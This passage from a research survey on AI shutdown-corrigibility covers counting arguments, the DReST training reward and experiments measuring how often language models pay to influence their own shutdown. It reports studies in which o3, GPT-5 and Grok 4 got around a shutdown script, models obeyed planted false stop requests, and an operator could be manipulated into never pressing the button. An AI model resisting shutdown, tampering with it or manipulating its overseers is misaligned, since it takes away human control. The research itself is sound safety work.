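Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first room gives a new goal. Staying in that room is now worth 50 and shutdown only 0.2, so the robot avoids shutdown. The new goal fits the training record as well as the old one, because the robot never visited these states in training. The same swap works for the other two rooms, and no two swaps produce the same goal. So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the robot avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 3/4. For a sufficiently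 patient agent with *n* states it can keep returning to, this lower bound is *n*/(*n* + 1).

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. That assumption implies that an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an unattended albino snake, and that each new way to misbehave makes good behaviour less likely. Real models learn general features of situations, such as theft, and apply them to new cases.

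This objection seems right, and one of Krakovna and Kramar's own examples supports it. An agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The goal it had learned was wrong but not arbitrary, since the end was where the coin had always been in training.

The counting argument still works with a weaker assumption. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most *c* times as likely as each of the goals made from it by a swap. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability at least *n*/(*n* + *c*). With three rooms, this lower bound is 75% if *c* is 1 but only about 3% if *c* is 100. Thorstad in effect expects *c* to be large when a shutdown request is clear and well motivated. That may be true of current models, but someone has to measure *c* to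 find out.

### Rewarding an agent for choosing at random

Thornley's way of training agents towards POST is a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series of runs, and can't see or remember which lengths of life it chose before. Its reward for run *i* is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *s*/*m*

Here *s* is the agent's score on the task and *m* is the best score available for the length it chose, so the agent gets no extra reward just because a longer length allows more work. The number of available lengths is *k*, and *n* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

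Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen a short life in seven of its first ten runs and a long one in three. An even split would be five each. Another short life earns 0.9² = 0.81 times its usual reward, while a long life earns 1.23 times. The agent would do better to choose the length it has chosen less often, but it has no information about which that is, so its best policy is to choose at random.

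Cullen and colleagues judge the result with two measures, usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the best possible score that an agent gets, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 for an agent that always picks the same length. Despite its name, this measure tests for POST, and an agent could score 1 on it and still give something up to delay shutdown when it faces a lottery.

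In theory, the best policy under DReST gets the maximum score on both measures, but by the formula above, this depends on the number of runs in the series. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an even split is best for a series of 32 runs, the number Cullen and colleagues use. For 64 runs, an agent earns about 1% more by choosing one length only about a third of the time, because the reward for a neglected length grows so quickly. This matters little for POST, which requires only that the agent sometimes chooses each length.

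### Does training for POST produce Neutrality?

Cullen and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that DReST roughly halved how often language models paid to influence their own shutdown, but those results are out of date. The mean probability had fallen from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. In an update of 7 October 2026, Cullen and colleagues explained that the order in which the prompts listed the options had partly driven these results. They reran the experiments on four other models, with the options in random order and time for the model to reason before it answered.

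The new training set has 2,048 prompts. In most of them, a model chooses between a short and a long life and between better and worse work. For example, an analysis might score 5 or 3 in a short life and 9 or 7 in a long one. Cullen and colleagues trained each model five times with DReST and five times with an ordinary reward for the score.

They then tested the models on 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. In one, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown. It will score 3 if it shuts down early and 9 if late. It can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the work takes time, so the scores drop to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at both lengths, so a neutral agent would never write it. A second test used 300 prompts in which the expected gain was small.

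| Model | Entropy score, ordinary reward | Entropy score, DReST | Pays to influence shutdown, ordinary reward | Pays to influence shutdown, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

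Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above in every case. DReST therefore worked as designed on choices between certain lives, and it moved all four models in the right direction on lotteries. But Neutrality requires 0% in the last four columns, and the trained models are far above that.

One worry is that DReST just makes models more random about everything, which would pull any high rate down towards 50%. Cullen and colleagues have a good reply for Qwen3-14B, whose rate on the second test fell below 50%. The reply is weaker for Granite, whose rate fell only to 48% and varied a lot between training runs. But the trained models still chose sensibly in control prompts. For instance, they influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the score at one or both lengths without lowering it at either.

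Thornley's theorem helps to interpret the gap between the two kinds of result. The entropy estimate uses eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly random model would score only about 0.90. gpt-oss-20b scores close to that, so it chooses between lengths almost at random, yet it pays to influence shutdown three times out of four. If it satisfies POST, it must violate at least one of the other conditions that lead to Neutrality. An obvious candidate is the condition against costly shifts, which Thornley expects models to satisfy after ordinary training. Experimenters could test this by asking models, in prompts that don't mention shutdown, whether they would pay to bias a wheel that selects among ice cream flavours they have no preference between.

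Cullen and colleagues also trained small neural networks to collect coins in grid worlds, where a button delays shutdown. Networks trained with DReST scored about 0.75 on entropy, compared with 0 for those trained with an ordinary reward. The DReST networks also scored 11% or 17% higher on usefulness in new grids, depending on the learning algorithm, which surprised the researchers. Choosing randomly may have kept these networks from memorising the training grids.

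### A reward for Neutrality+

DReST is designed to train agents to satisfy POST, with Neutrality+ left to follow from other conditions. Trainers might prefer a reward that is maximised by Neutrality+ behaviour itself, in which the agent adds up its expected utility at each length of life and ignores how likely each length is. A simple candidate divides each run's score by the probability that the agent's policy would produce a life of that length.

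In the main paperclip example, an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1. Its expected reward is

0.9 × (1/0.9) + 0.1 × (3/0.1) = 4

An agent that resists expects 0 + 2 = 2 by the same calculation. The probabilities cancel, so the reward favours allowing shutdown.

This reward has a practical defect and a theoretical one. If a length has a one-in-a-million chance, the rare run that reaches it earns a million times its score, so a trainer would need an enormous number of runs to learn anything from the reward. The theoretical defect is that the reward scores whole policies. Before a coin toss, planning to resist shutdown after a good result can raise the agent's average score for a long life, so the best policy under this reward includes that plan. After a good result, Neutrality+ requires the agent to allow shutdown, but the reward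 would train it to resist.

A trainer could instead divide by the probability of each length given everything the agent has seen so far. But the agent's objective would then change each time it learned something, and it isn't clear that any single reward can make one policy best under all of those objectives.

### What models do when told to stop

Experiments on today's language models mostly address a different question, whether a model stops when told to. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction in the prompt to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%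 for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and counted a run as a failure if the model did anything except immediately ask for the next problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs at first, and in 84% when the prompt warned it that it must allow shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over the task and explained how to comply. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

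The DeepMind researchers conclude that the models were trying to finish a task they thought they still had to do, and that the original setup is poor evidence of a drive to survive. A commenter objected that the classic argument predicts this behavior, because shutdown would stop a model from finishing its task. On this view, the clearer prompt outweighed that reason to avoid shutdown. Both could be right, because the First Theorem requires only a preference for carrying on, not a survival drive, and its prediction changes if a prompt changes that preference.

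*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) reports broader tests, which insert a request to stop at various points in recorded coding sessions and let the model check a digital signature to see whether the request is genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of responses didn't comply on three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest overall rate for any model on one set of tasks, at 11.7%.

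Without the signature check, that model's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. In runs without the check, the researchers also planted false requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, while Qwen stopped for none. A model that obeys shutdown requests from anyone is also easy to sabotage. Thornley's requirements don't mention this problem, because in his model every button press is genuine.

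These results give evidence mainly about the first of those requirements, that the agent shuts down when told to. They give much less about the second, that the agent neither prevents nor causes the instruction. *ShutdownMod* points out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would get a perfect score. The maths test lets a model tamper with the shutdown script, but only after the warning arrives. All three studies give the model its task in the prompt, so they don't show how a model would act on a hidden goal learned in training.

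The tests also don't show which formal proposal, if any, describes a model that complies. The model may rank instructions above its task, take the request as evidence about what its user wants, or gain nothing by continuing. These three kinds of agent would behave differently from one another if the request were less clear or the task more valuable. Cullen and colleagues' prompts come closer to testing a theorem, because each one states the probabilities and the scores, so an exact prediction follows from Neutrality.

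### When proofs are cheap

The theoretical side of the subject has also changed, because AI models settled a series of famous open problems in mathematics between October and December 2026. A computer can check many of these proofs line by line. No AI-written proof about shutdown or corrigibility appears to have become public by early December, but there are so many new manuscripts that one could easily go unnoticed, so a team should search again before starting on a problem.

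Most theorems in this field have short proofs that use little beyond algebra and probability. Current models can very likely prove many results of that kind once someone has stated them exactly. Famous problems in mathematics have exact statements, in terms that mathematicians agreed on long ago. But shutdown research has at least four competing accounts of what a safe agent is, from Soares and colleagues, Thornley, Carey and Everitt, and Hudson, and people still disagree about what should count as interference.

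A correct proof can also be useless, because its assumptions may rule out the agents we care about. Thornley's condition against costly shifts, in its January 2026 form, conflicts with the ban on preferences between lotteries that don't share all their lengths. A prover asked to derive Neutrality from the two would have succeeded, and a proof checker would have accepted the result, but the theorem would have applied to no agent that wants more paperclips on average at each length. A team can check for this problem by asking the prover for an example of an agent that meets every assumption. If the prover can't find one, the theorem may not apply to any agent.

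Other problems are in the definitions, which proof checkers do not assess. By Hudson's definition, a robot's goal can be corrigible even though the robot locks the control room door. Nayebi's agents create safe successors because the model defines the action that way. Even if the mathematics is correct in both cases, someone still has to compare the formal statement with what an owner would want from a real machine. Small worked examples are a good way to do this. The example of the robot with the door and the worn-out relay takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows failures that are hard to see in a general theorem.

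AI provers can also help a team test its definitions and theorems. The team can propose ten definitions of interference and ask a model to find, for each one, an agent that doesn't interfere under that definition but still keeps its owner away from the button. It can also drop a theorem's assumptions one at a time to see which ones the proof needs. This work used to take weeks, so researchers often published one definition and waited for critics to find its flaws. A team of two can now look for most of those flaws before publishing.

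This also makes one of the three tests for choosing a problem less important, namely whether there is an earlier partial result. Such a result was valuable partly because it helped a team judge how long a proof would take. If an attempt takes an afternoon, the team can just try. The other two tests, that the question is exact and that the answer doesn't depend on how trained models behave, matter as much as ever.

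Small teams did well here even before they had AI provers to help. Thornley wrote the papers on the shutdown theorems and on POST alone, and Holtman, Petersen, Hudson and Nayebi were also sole authors. Krakovna and Kramar worked as a pair, as did Carey and Everitt. *Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* had four authors each. The recent experimental papers, *ShutdownMod* and the one by Cullen and colleagues, had six each, which is still a small number for AI research. Author counts leave out critics, though, and some of the most useful objections to POST came from people who commented on drafts online. A small team will still need readers like that, because a prover can't detect that the team has proved the wrong thing.

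### Open question

**Which reward makes Neutrality+ behaviour the best policy?**

- *Assumptions:* An agent learns from many runs and can't remember earlier ones. Chance events happen during each run, and the agent sees some of them before it makes later choices. Whatever it does, every length of life keeps at least some fixed minimum probability. The trainer knows the environment and sees the agent's actions, scores and lengths of life, but not its beliefs.
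- *To prove or refute:* Some rule for computing rewards from what the trainer knows has as its best policies exactly those that satisfy Neutrality+ at every step, including after news. An environment in which no reward has this property would refute it.
- *Nearest known result:* DReST makes random choice between lengths the best policy when the agent chooses between certain lives, at least for short enough series of runs. Dividing each score by the probability of its length gives Neutrality+ behaviour when the agent makes a single choice, but the coin toss shows that it can fail once news arrives between choices.
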